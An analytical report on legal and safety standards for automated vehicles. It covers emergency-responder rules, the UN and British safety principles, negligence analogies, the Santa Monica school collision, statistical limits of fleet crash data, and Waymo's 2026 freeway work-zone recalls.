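Companies must now run a dedicated telephone line for emergency officials whenever their vehicles are on public roads, and someone who knows the vehicle's situation must answer within 30 seconds. Officials near a car must also be able to reach such a person within 30 seconds through a two-way voice link. Remote assistants must be able to immobilise the car, bring it to a controlled stop and follow first responders' instructions.

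A dedicated line should prevent another 53-minute wait if the company has enough staff during a disaster. But the limit covers only how quickly someone answers, and moving a stuck car can take much longer. The law firm blog Inside Global Tech also warns that federal law might override the requirement for a voice device, because the federal government normally regulates vehicle design.

Passengers have weaker protection. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a means of two-way contact with them if a failure endangers them, but that provision sets no time limit for an answer.

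Officials can also clear an area of automated vehicles with an *emergency geofencing message*, which identifies the area and how long vehicles must avoid it. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or stay away, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

Such an order suits a large fire or a long police standoff. It is less useful in the first moments of an emergency, since a car at 25 mph can travel about 1.3 km in two minutes. It would also have been poorly suited to Interstate 280, where the officers needed to hold traffic back only while they cleared debris. Cars therefore still have to interpret instructions from officers at the scene.

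A false order could keep robotaxis out of a neighbourhood or send them onto streets that ambulances need, so companies have to verify who sent it. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a January 2026 draft, would let a broad range of people issue these orders, including dispatchers, first responders and police officers. A company could reduce the risk by keeping new cars out as soon as an order arrives and checking with the dispatch centre before moving cars already inside the area.

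The rule for ending an order is less cautious. An earlier draft banned vehicles from the area until the agency that issued the order allowed them to return. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department changed the definition after companies and others objected that the draft went beyond the state's vehicle code. An order now lasts for the period officials first specify, unless they extend it. If a fire outlasts that period and nobody extends the order, the restriction ends while the danger remains. A company following the asymmetric rule would ask the agency whether the area was safe before sending its cars back.

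## Whether the human-driver standard fits hazards a machine cannot see

After a crash, regulators and courts have to decide whether the car should have done better, and most start by asking what a careful human driver would have done. That question is easy to answer for a stalled truck in plain view, but harder when the car missed a gesture that any driver would have understood, or detected a pedestrian in fog whom no driver could have seen.

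### The UN regulations

On June 24, 2026, a UN forum in Geneva adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems (ADSs) in two votes. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 treaty whose members accept each other's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 has the same requirements but falls under a 1998 treaty without mutual recognition. The United States, Canada and China voted for the GTR, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026).

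Neither text binds manufacturers yet. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft regulation to the 62 members of the 1958 treaty on July 30. Unless more than a fifth of them (at least 13) object within six months, it will take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave a much earlier date, about a month after the vote, which the treaty notice contradicts.

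A GTR does not bind manufacturers directly. Each country is expected to start the process of adopting some or all of it into national law, and a country that decides it can't must explain why in writing, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance on ADSs and will take comments until July 2027, GlobalAutoRegs reports.

The core requirement is that an automated driving system be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, but it must also operate without creating unreasonable risk, according to *UN automated driving regulation a step change for global AV use* (Gardner, 2026). The second requirement matters because a car could match a human driver and still create a danger that its makers could have removed cheaply.

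The regulations rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring than on tests with fixed pass marks, according to session reports published with *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) by UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the forum. The manufacturer therefore first works out what a careful driver would do, then has to persuade an approval authority.

A proposed amendment to UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes the human driver as a "technology-neutral comparator" and would have manufacturers explain how they apply the idea. They may build a model of a driver, list the behaviours of a good one, or combine the two, and no approach is presumed better. This flexibility is reasonable while the methods are still developing, but two companies could use it to reach different conclusions about the same street. The forum could adopt the guidance in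 March 2027, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

### Britain's draft safety principles

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to prepare safety principles for self-driving vehicles. The principles must aim to make the vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government may aim higher, but it chose not to in the draft it published in June 2026. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) gives as reasons that nobody had defined a measurable higher standard and that going beyond the UN rules would probably delay cars that might save lives. The department also argues that the bar is already well above the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

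Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought the human-driver standard was too low for machines with better sensors. When the previous government proposed the same standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it. Some opponents wanted a higher standard, and others doubted that the cars could meet this one.

Three of the ten draft principles apply directly to hazards that a car can't perceive. Under Principle 3, a vehicle should predict, detect and respond to hazards, including potential ones. Under Principle 4, it should adapt to the road and weather and keep safe margins. Under Principle 9, it must operate only within its design limits, recognise them and have a strategy for when it might exceed them. A car that can't detect ice could satisfy all three by slowing down on a freezing bridge or staying off it, but not by driving normally because its sensors showed no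 ice.

The consultation closed on September 9, according to Wired-Gov's *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026). In *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, the industry group techUK supports the "careful and competent" standard and asks for more guidance on applying it. The law firm Stewarts wants to replace the draft's wording that vehicles "seek to" minimise risk with a firmer requirement that they take active steps to do so, according to Clinch and Chamberlayne in *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport And Centre For Connected And Autonomous*.

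The department still has to analyse the consultation responses. The final statement of safety principles should go to Parliament in 2027, and ministers may also use it when deciding whether to investigate a crash or penalise a company (Lightwood, 2026, *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*).

### Hazards that both could perceive

The human standard works well when a driver and an ADS could both have recognised the danger. On a day of flash flood warnings, a careful driver who saw water that might be impassable would have stopped. The San Antonio car had detected the water, so it should have stopped too. An ADS should also stop for a school bus with its lights flashing, as a careful driver would.

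Investigators need to know what the car detected. The UN regulations require vehicles to record safety-relevant data, which is most useful when the software produces a separate list of the objects it detects. Some newer systems use one AI model for the whole process, from camera images to steering. Japan has warned the UN working group that such systems make it hard to trace the cause of a crash, according to a summary on GlobalAutoRegs. An investigator might find that the camera recorded a fallen wire, but not whether the software recognised it.

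### Hazards that only a human would recognise

When a construction worker turns a handheld stop sign or a pedestrian carries a disco ball, any driver understands the scene. An automated driving system (ADS) may detect every surface and still not understand what is happening. Under the human-driver standard, the car must still do what a careful driver would do, and the unusual object does not excuse its makers if it fails.

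Negligence law makes allowances for physical disability, which may at first seem to excuse automated vehicles that cannot perceive a hazard. The American Law Institute's Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of US case law, compares a disabled person with a reasonably careful person who has the same disability. In *Roberts v. State of Louisiana* (1981), a blind man walking without his cane through a building he knew well bumped into an elderly man, who fell and broke his hip. The court found that the blind man had not been negligent.

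Courts compare a blind person's conduct with that of a careful person who is also blind, and a manufacturer could argue by analogy that the law should compare its car with a careful driver who has the car's sensors. But courts make this allowance because people do not choose to be blind and need to get around. A company chooses its car's sensors and when to put the car on the road. The allowance also does not extend to driving, and someone who can't see well enough to drive must not do so, however careful they are.

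The disability rule is worth keeping insofar as it requires people to compensate for what they can't do. A blind person crossing an unfamiliar street may need a cane or a companion. An ADS might compensate by slowing down, requesting help or operating within a smaller operational design domain (ODD), broadly in line with Principle 9.

Inexperience is a closer analogy for unfamiliar hazards, and courts make no allowance for it. In *Nettleship v. Weston* (1971), a learner driver in England hit a lamp post and injured the man teaching her. The Court of Appeal held her to the standard of a competent, experienced driver, even though nobody expected her to meet it. An ADS is in much the same position when it first encounters an object it was not trained on, such as a disco ball. The analogy fails after that first encounter, because a learner improves alone, while a company can use one car's mistake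 to train its whole fleet and so has less excuse for repeating it.

### Hazards that only the machine detects

Radar can detect a pedestrian in fog too thick for human eyes. The law doesn't require a literal reading of the human standard, which would let the car hit that pedestrian because a careful driver would have hit them too. Nobody is likely to defend that result. The Restatement counts above-average skill or knowledge as one of the circumstances in judging someone's care. A driver with exceptional eyesight who spots a child in the dark isn't excused from responding just because most drivers would have missed her.

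Days after the 2018 Tempe crash, the city's police chief suggested that any driver would have struggled to avoid Elaine Herzberg as she came out of the shadows. The police later concluded that an attentive operator could have avoided her. The argument about human eyesight was irrelevant to judging the software, because the car's radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact.

It is less clear whether better sensors should also allow a car to go faster. Suppose fog limits human sight and the car's cameras to 20 m, and radar reliably detects pedestrians at 40 m. By the earlier stopping-distance formula, with braking at 7 m/s², a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds can safely do about 33 km/h. An ADS that reacts in half a second could do about 74 km/h and still stop for a pedestrian. But if a large branch lay in the road and the radar missed it, the cameras would detect it at 20 m and the car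 would hit it at about 60 km/h.

In this example, the car can detect pedestrians from farther away than a human can, but it has no such advantage with branches. Comparing it to a person with excellent eyesight is misleading because that person sees everything better. A sensible rule would require the car to respond to anything it detects, and let it drive faster than a careful human only if it can detect every common hazard on that road at that longer distance.

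The analogy also creates an awkward incentive, because if a car's duty depends on what its own sensors can do, a company could lower that duty by fitting worse ones. Unlike a driver, who can't be blamed for having ordinary eyes, a manufacturer that left out a cheap radar made a decision, and someone has to be able to judge that decision as well as the driving.

### Hazards that neither can perceive

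Neither a driver nor an ADS can see a child behind a parked van. The human-driver standard still offers guidance, because careful drivers are supposed to anticipate hazards they cannot see. The assured-clear-distance rule is a strict version of this expectation, and negligence law has a looser one.

*Jackson v. Murray* (2015) concerned a 13-year-old girl who stepped out from behind a school minibus on a country road in Scotland and was hit by a car doing about 50 mph. The courts found the driver negligent because he had not slowed down in case a child ran out. The UK Supreme Court divided responsibility equally between the girl and the driver. But in *Moore v. Poyner* (1975), the English Court of Appeal cleared a driver who was passing a parked coach at 30 mph when a six-year-old ran out. It did not expect drivers to slow down enough to rule out every such accident.

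The school minibus was a specific sign that children might be near, which helps explain the different results. An ADS can use the same signs and combine them with a map, a clock and reports from other cars. A company can also foresee much more than one driver can. A driver in Atlanta in May 2026 had no particular reason to know that a robotaxi had floated away in San Antonio a month before, but Waymo did. "Foreseeable to a careful driver" is therefore too lenient a test for decisions a company makes for its whole fleet, such as how the cars respond to water on the road.

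Some hazards give no warning, such as a manhole that explodes directly under the car. A careful driver would not be negligent for failing to avoid one, and an automated vehicle company should not be held negligent either unless its design made the harm worse.

The law also excuses some poor choices in a sudden emergency, because a driver with a second to decide can't weigh the options. This excuse fits an ADS badly because its engineers chose the response months earlier, with time to test it. Cruise could hardly use it to defend a car that pulled over with a woman underneath. The law can still excuse a crash if no braking system could have stopped the car in the distance available. That excuse is weak if the driver or ADS was going too fast for the place, or should have expected the emergency, such as a child running out near a school.

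The European Commission has dropped the comparison with human drivers for automated parking systems. It requires them to avoid every collision, even in tests where a moving object starts out of view. These systems drive slowly and can use sensors mounted in the parking garage, though the manufacturer remains responsible if it relies on those sensors. No manufacturer could guarantee the same on a city street unless its vehicles drove at walking pace.

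### Competing standards

William Widen, a law professor, and Phil Koopman proposed in *Winning the Imitation Game* (2023) that a "computer driver" should owe other people the same duty of care as a human one, and that the manufacturer should be liable for any breach. A computer that runs a red light would be negligent if a person doing the same would be. The main attraction is that a claimant can show a jury what the car did without paying experts to search its software for a defect.

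The human-driver standard works for hazards that both the car and a human driver could perceive, and for those that only a human would recognise. It also covers a child hidden from view, as long as the jury considers how the car was driving before she appeared. It is weakest for hazards that only the car detects. Ordinary negligence law would require the car to act on what it detected, but a comparison with a human driver can't determine which sensors it should have had.

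Others would raise the standard above the human level wherever the sensors allow it. This would reward earlier detection, and the Department for Transport cites research suggesting that it would make the public much more willing to accept the cars. But a "higher than human" standard needs a number or a list of behaviours, and respondents also expected most of the behaviours they suggested from a careful human. A narrower rule, that a car must use whatever its sensors reliably detect, would provide much of the benefit and be easier to apply.

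Under the Restatement's product liability test, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. Suppose a pair of corner sensors costs $400 per car and, over the car's life, cuts the chance of seriously injuring a hidden child from 3 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000. If such an injury counts as a loss of $5 million, the sensors prevent $1,000 of expected harm, and a company that left them out would struggle to defend its decision. If they reduced the chance by only 1 in 100,000, they would prevent $50 of expected harm, and the company could defend leaving them out.

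This closes the loophole about fitting worse sensors. It also suits floodwater and ice, where the choice is between designs and a comparison with human eyesight can't resolve it. The drawback is cost, because the claimant usually needs experts, internal documents and a plausible alternative design, which few people with an injury such as a broken wrist can afford. Widen and Koopman's proposal is partly a response to this problem.

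The table compares these three standards.

| Who could perceive the hazard | Same duty as a human driver | Higher duty where sensors allow | Product liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both, such as a stalled truck in plain view | Avoid it if a careful driver would | Avoid it even when a human's slower reaction would cause a crash | Did a reasonable design exist that would have avoided it? |
| Only the human, such as a worker turning a loose stop sign | Understand it, compensate or stay away | The same | Would more training, a fallback or a smaller ODD have prevented the harm? |
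| Only the machine, such as a pedestrian in fog | Respond once the car has detected it | Respond, and use the sensors' full reliable range | Did the software waste data it had, or lack a cheap sensor? |
| Neither, such as a child behind a van | Slow down if the danger is foreseeable | Slow down, using maps and shared reports as well | Was there a better speed rule or an affordable way to see sooner? |

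A fourth approach is to judge the whole fleet by its crash rate. Mark Geistfeld, another law professor, proposed in 2017 that a manufacturer should normally satisfy its duty on driving performance if tests before sale show that its vehicles are at least twice as safe as conventional ones. This approach focuses on the number of people hurt and avoids punishing a company for one strange crash when its cars prevent many ordinary ones.

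But an average can hide a defect. Suppose human drivers would injure 100 people over some distance and a robotaxi fleet injures 20, five of them by driving into floods that any careful driver would have avoided. The fleet would easily meet a standard based on the average, and the company would have no legal reason to fix how its vehicles respond to floods. The Department for Transport rejected a numerical target for other reasons: Britain has too few automated vehicles to produce meaningful figures, and crash counts arrive too late to help decide whether to allow a vehicle on the road. Crash rates are useful evidence on whether a fleet should operate at all, but they are a poor test of how it handled a particular hazard.

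Compensation doesn't have to depend on any of these standards. Under a British law of 2018, an insurer must pay when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, and the victim does not have to prove negligence. The law may not cover the robotaxis that began carrying passengers in London in September 2026, because they have a safety driver, according to Anthony Gold's *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026). Where the law does apply, the insurer must pay the victim even if the car could not perceive the hazard, and regulators can consider separately whether the car drove well enough.

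### How engineers build a reference driver

A reference driver is a model of a "careful and competent" human driver that engineers can simulate. They decide what the driver notices, how long the driver takes to react and how hard the driver brakes or steers. They then simulate that driver in the car's position and compare the driver's results with the car's.

UN Regulation No. 157, an earlier rule for automated lane keeping, contains a simple model of how a human driver responds when another car cuts in. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge that the other car is a danger and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. Braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, about 7.6 m/s². At 60 km/h, this driver covers 19 m before the brakes begin to work.

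Waymo's model is called NIEON, for a driver who is "non-impaired" with "eyes always on the conflict". Its developers studied recordings of human drivers in crashes and near-crashes. They marked when each scene first departed from what the driver would have expected, when the danger became plain, and when the driver responded. People react faster to a sudden, obvious threat than to one that develops slowly, so the model's reaction time varies with the situation. In 2022 Waymo tested it on reconstructions of fatal crashes in Arizona, with the model as the driver responding to someone else's mistake. NIEON avoided 62.5% of those crashes and Waymo's software avoided 75%.

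NIEON is a demanding standard in that it assumes a driver who always watches the road, which no real person does. But it models only how the driver responds once a danger appears. It does little to assess whether the driver should have slowed down, changed lanes or chosen another street beforehand, and those precautions are most of what a careful driver can do about unseen hazards. It is also a poor test in fog. A simulated human who can't see the pedestrian hits them at full speed, so almost any braking by the automated vehicle looks good in comparison.

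Behaviour-based methods cover more of these hazards. British officials have adapted driving examiners' framework for automated vehicles, according to the Department for Transport. The Dutch vehicle authority defines a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to enter the national training programme for examiners. An examiner would notice a car going too fast past a row of parked vehicles even if nobody stepped out. An examiner's assessment depends more on judgement than a simulation does, and examiners may disagree.

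### The Santa Monica collision

At about 8:30 a.m. on January 23, 2026, an empty Waymo car was heading north on 24th Street in Santa Monica, California, having just dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last of five vehicles queuing in the southbound lane, went around its front and crossed quickly behind a large SUV. The Waymo was traveling at 17 mph and braked, but it hit her, causing minor injuries. The speed limit there was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet (12 m) back, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

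Waymo said the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. According to Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. An impact at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14 mph, so if both figures are right, the difference may have spared her a serious injury.

If the car and a human driver both braked at 7 m/s², the gap between 6 and 14 mph means the car reacted about 0.3 seconds sooner, which is plausible for a computer. Judged only on how its car responded once the girl was visible, Waymo does well by the human standard.

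### Whether a careful driver would have been slower

Waymo's comparison appears to assume that the human driver also starts at 17 mph. Critics replied that a careful driver would not have been going that fast past a queue of cars outside a school at drop-off time. NHTSA is investigating whether the car used appropriate caution given the time, the school and the young pedestrians nearby, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press article *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*.

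If the car had been traveling at 15 mph instead of 17, it would have stopped before reaching the girl, whatever its reaction time, assuming she appeared at the same distance and the car braked equally hard. Braking distance is proportional to the difference between the squares of the starting and ending speeds. That difference is 17² − 6², or 253, for slowing from 17 to 6 mph, and 15², or 225, for stopping completely from 15 mph.

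The table extends this to the human driver, using assumed reaction times of 0.5 seconds for the Waymo and 0.8 seconds for the human. These put the girl about 7.4 m away when she became visible. The times are illustrative, but they reproduce Waymo's two impact speeds.

| Speed when the girl appeared | Impact with the Waymo's reaction | Impact with the human's reaction |
|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | 6 mph | 14 mph |
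| 15 mph | None | 9 mph |
| 14 mph | None | 5 mph |
| 13 mph | None | None |

On these assumptions, a human driver going 3 mph slower would have done about as well as the Waymo, and one going 4 mph slower would not have hit her. The dispute is therefore about whether a careful driver would have been doing 13 or 14 mph on that street instead of 17.

The real margins may have been even smaller. The girl came from the car's left and was hit near its front-right headlight, so she had almost crossed its path. A slower car would also have arrived a little later, perhaps after she had passed. But that would have been partly luck, because another child might have been a step behind.

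Waymo has a reasonable case. The car was traveling 8 mph under the speed limit. Police said the girl had crossed away from the crosswalk and the crossing guard. Most drivers passing a line of queued cars don't expect someone to run out from between them. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published its preliminary account in March, and the account does not compare the car with a human driver.

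The case for a lower speed is stronger. Drop-off time outside a school is about as clear a warning of hidden children as a driver can get, much like the minibus in *Jackson v. Murray*. The car had just stopped in front of that school, and 12 m earlier its legal limit would have been 15 mph. Children getting out of cars don't stay inside the school zone. A jury could reasonably find that a careful driver would have stayed at 15 mph or less until the queue ended.

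Product liability law leads to a similar conclusion. The obvious alternative design is a rule that keeps cars to 15 mph near schools at drop-off and pick-up times. Driving 200 m at 15 mph instead of 17 adds about 3.5 seconds. In California, once a claimant shows that a design caused an injury, the manufacturer may have to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. That would be hard to prove if the benefit was saving 3.5 seconds in an empty car. But one child's minor injuries would barely change a fleet-wide crash rate.

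Researchers could measure the human speed instead of relying on opinion. They could film the street at 8:30 on school days to see how fast attentive drivers pass the queue, or ask driving examiners to drive it without telling them why. Under Britain's draft Principle 10, comparisons with human drivers should use data from similar places and circumstances. Waymo could then rerun its model with the human starting at the measured speed.

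## Testing whether a system is ready and whether a repair has worked

Whichever standard regulators choose, someone has to check whether a car meets it before it carries passengers, and again after every repair. Developers rely on simulation, track tests, road miles and a safety case, all of which have large gaps for rare hazards. In 2026 Waymo tried several times to keep its cars out of closed freeway lanes, but cars still drove into closures after each of the first three attempts.

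### What each kind of test can show

Simulation lets a developer repeat a dangerous scene thousands of times without hurting anyone. In one study, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in the place of one driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. (The 2022 comparison with the NIEON model gave 75% for the responding role, so the choice of crashes and assumptions probably matters.)

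A simulator often gives the planner a correct list of the objects around the car. This tests how the car responds to a traffic cone it has recognised, but not whether it would recognise the cone. Replaying recorded sensor data tests recognition better, but the recording contains only what the sensors detected from the original path, so it becomes less useful once the simulated car leaves that path.

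Track tests use real sensors, cones and asphalt, so engineers may discover a problem that nobody put into the simulator, such as glare from a wet reflective strip. But a crew can build only a limited number of layouts in a week, and only ones it has thought of.

The main advantage of testing on public roads is that they contain hazards nobody listed. But it is a slow way to learn about any particular rare hazard, and other people bear some of the risk.

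A safety case combines this evidence into an argument that the system is safe. Waymo says that for its own safety case it divides up the possible hazards, sets acceptance criteria and assesses the evidence before releasing a new version. An assessor can use a safety case to find the assumption on which a claim depends, which is partly why the new UN regulations rely on safety cases so heavily. But the argument adds no new evidence about the car. If the claim that a car recognises closed lanes is based on 200 closures marked with cones, the evidence that it would recognise a lane closed by a patrol car is weak.

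### The rule of three

Suppose a dangerous event happens at an average rate of λ per mile, and each event is independent of the others. The probability of driving N miles without one is e^(−λN). That probability falls to 5% when

λN = ln 20 ≈ 3

If a fleet drives N miles without an event, an engineer can be 95% confident that the event rate is below about 3/N per mile (the *rule of three*). To show that an event happens less than once in 10 million miles, the fleet must drive about 30 million miles without one. If one event occurs, the fleet needs about 47 million miles in total, and if two occur, it needs about 63 million.

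Waymo has said its fleet drives over 4 million miles a week, so it could cover 30 million miles in under eight weeks. Most of those miles contain no closed lane, flood or fallen wire, so for a particular hazard it makes more sense to count encounters rather than miles. A fleet that has passed 300 closures without entering one has shown that it enters fewer than about 1 in 100 closures of that kind.

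The rule also assumes that events are independent, which is doubtful for cars that share software. In April 2024, six Waymo cars got stuck in a coned-off area by a Highway 101 ramp in San Francisco. According to The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp* (2024), one car had pulled over there on its way to the depot, and the others followed it in, along with some human drivers. Statistically, this was closer to one mistake than six, and 50 cars passing one well-marked closure in a night would similarly be closer to one success than 50.

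### What a software change does to the evidence

Miles driven without an event are evidence about the software version that drove them. Suppose a company releases a new version every four weeks and its fleet drives 4 million miles a week. Each version covers 16 million miles, which can at best show that the event rate is below about one in 5 million miles. No single version would reach 30 million miles, even if the company drove for years.

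Waymo deals with this in its published crash figures by combining all its releases. It says that splitting the miles into smaller groups would weaken the statistics, and that it relies on its safety case to judge new releases. The combined figures are a fair measure of the service's record so far, but a poor way to judge a recent update. The school-bus failure, for example, began with a change to the prediction software.

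Discarding all the old evidence after every change would be excessive. A new voice for passenger announcements, for example, should not affect braking. A developer could still count the old test miles for hazards that a change cannot affect, and rerun the tests for the rest. But a change to prediction or to the planner's priorities can affect almost anything, so the developer would need a good argument for each hazard it did not retest.

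### Waymo's fleet figures

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers. This rate is 82% lower, which amounts to 841 fewer crashes. The rate of crashes with a serious injury or a death was 95% lower, which amounts to 55 fewer crashes.

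The human rate comes from police-reported crashes and mileage in the same counties. Waymo's researchers give more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, and adjust upward for the 32% of injury crashes not reported to police. They count Waymo's crashes regardless of fault, and exclude freeways because the company has driven too few miles on them.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, made its own comparison of human driving with about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81% fewer injury crashes for Waymo, very close to the company's own figure. For all crashes that a person would normally report to the police, the reduction was 68%. It ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was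 4% higher than that of human drivers.

Some critics object that the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the comparison mostly shows how well automatic emergency braking works, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). However, Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re studied insurance claims over 25 million miles and found that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than the general vehicle population and 90% fewer than vehicles from model years 2018 to 2021. This suggests that the age of the cars explains little of the gap, although the comparison with newer cars still includes distracted drivers.

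The figures are weaker evidence about deaths. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show that it has a lower rate. Waymo has driven fewer miles than that, and its record includes a fatal crash. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit them, according to the Arizona Daily Star's *Data*. Waymo accepts that it does not yet have enough miles to test for a difference in fatal crashes.

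The improvement also varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. The IIHS study, *Rise of the machines*, found that Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers do, while other vehicles hit them from behind only 40% less often. These figures show no sign that cautious braking has made rear-end crashes more common overall. But Waymo's comparison excludes crashes without contact with its car, so it would leave out a collision between two drivers who braked for a stopped robotaxi.

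### Why a good average can hide a repeated failure

Waymo argues that its cars must be able to handle many of the challenging situations that people face, because its crash rate would otherwise be higher. This reasoning holds for common situations, such as drivers running red lights, but not for rare ones or for mistakes that have not yet led to a crash.

Waymo's recall filings for 2026 list 24 cases of its cars entering closed freeway lanes or work zones, with no collisions. The comparison leaves out freeways, so it would not have counted even a collision. The federal crash data also missed such cases. It showed no incidents related to freeway construction in Phoenix, where six Waymo cars drove into freeway closures in April, the Arizona Daily Star reports.

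If one such case in 50 would seriously injure a worker, 24 cases would cause about half a serious injury on average, which would hardly change a total of 55 serious crashes avoided. As in the earlier flood example, someone looking only at the average would miss the danger, here to road crews. Koopman similarly complains that dashboards of combined figures can serve as publicity that plays down unusual cases.

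### The freeway closures of April and May

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025. On April 11, 2026, one of its cars drove past ramp closure signs into a planned work zone in Phoenix, and five more did the same on April 19. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had changed its operations to improve how it learned of closures and responded to them.

On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones from the adjacent lane into lanes under construction. The April changes may have worked in Phoenix, where the closures were planned and the cars had missed a sign on the ramp, but they did not stop cars already on the freeway from crossing a line of cones.

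Waymo stopped freeway driving again the next day. Its safety board decided on June 8 to recall 3,871 vehicles, and the company filed the recall on June 12, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones*. According to the report for recall 26E035, the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. The report's separate field for the cause is blank.

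The version of the report that NHTSA received on June 17 only outlines the remedy, but the amended version that Waymo sent on July 2 is more specific. The new software recognises work zones better, ranks them above other freeway hazards, and slows the car when it detects that it may be in one. It also improves the car's response to emergency vehicles there. Outside the car, Waymo improved its handling of planned closures and gave remote assistance staff more ability to help a car that had entered one. Neither version describes how Waymo tested these changes.

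Most of these changes, such as ranking a work zone above other hazards or slowing down inside it, work only if the car has detected that there may be a work zone. A single detection failure could therefore defeat most of these protections at once. The main exception is the handling of planned closures, which depends on someone telling Waymo about the closure.

### The return to freeways and the new incidents

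Waymo installed the software between June 16 and June 29. It began resuming freeway driving on June 25, although press reports, including Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, date the return to July. The first incident covered by its next recall occurred on October 1, about 14 weeks after June 25.

A summer without an incident would have been weak evidence that the repair had worked. Before the repair, cars had entered closures on three dates in about 27 weeks of freeway service, or once every nine weeks. Even if the repair had done nothing, there would have been about a 21% chance of going 14 weeks without an incident (e^(−14/9)). By the rule of three, Waymo would have needed 27 weeks without an incident, until the end of December, to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen at all. These figures are rough because the fleet was growing and the pauses reduced the time at risk.

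Eight incidents followed between October 1 and November 6, according to Rivers. They presumably include the three cars that entered an active closure on US 101 near Burlingame on November 5, and the car that tried to pass a police traffic break on Interstate 280 the next day. Tiền Phong says that in all eight, the cars failed to identify lanes closed by cones, patrol vehicles or construction vehicles. On November 6, Waymo narrowed the conditions in which its cars could use freeways, to keep them away from closed lanes. Three more cars drove into a coned-off work area on November 9.

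California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo stopped commercial freeway rides in its other markets the same day (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). It continued to test on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel.

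| Repair | What followed |
|---|---|
| April: operational changes after the Phoenix closures | Seven cars entered closed lanes in the Bay Area on May 18 |
| June: new software and further operational changes | Eight incidents from October 1 to November 6 |
| November 6: tighter limits on freeway driving | Three incidents on November 9 |
| November 10–11: further restrictions, then no driverless freeway rides | No exposure, so no evidence about the software |

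On November 19 Waymo filed recall 26E086, which covers closed freeway lanes in general and all 4,488 of its vehicles. It includes vehicles with the fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems, while the June recall covered only the fifth. At the end of November Waymo had no final remedy. The restriction will stay until Waymo shows the state that its corrections work. According to CBS News, this requires evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations. The reported condition does not specify a number of tests or an acceptable failure rate.

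Waymo filed a second recall the same day, over the car that disregarded a police officer's stop signal once traffic hid the officer. The resulting collision happened in May, and Waymo finished installing a fix on November 6, The Straits Times reports. Waymo knows of only one such collision, so months without another will be very weak evidence that the fix works. But the fault has a clear mechanism, so it is easy to test directly. Engineers can hide the officer for one second, ten seconds or a minute, and check that the car stays stopped.

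### Tests that could have exposed the remaining fault

Nobody outside Waymo knows exactly what was still wrong with the software in October, or which tests the company had run. But its two explanations from June suggest some tests that would have had a good chance of finding the fault.

To separate the explanations, engineers could first replay the May 18 closures in simulation and give the planner the correct position of every cone. If the car still drives between the cones, the planner's priorities are wrong. If it stays out, they would run the scene again from the raw sensor data to test whether the car recognises the closure. If a repaired car passes only when it is given the correct positions, the repair has not fixed recognition.

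To test the priorities, the scenario needs a second hazard that pushes the car towards the closure. For instance, a truck could drift towards the car from the far side, so that moving between the cones looks like an escape. Entering an empty closed lane can be right if the car would otherwise hit someone, so the test should not fail every entry. A reasonable rule for passing is that the car may cross the cones only when braking in its own lane would not prevent the collision, and must then slow down and leave the closed lane as soon as it safely can.

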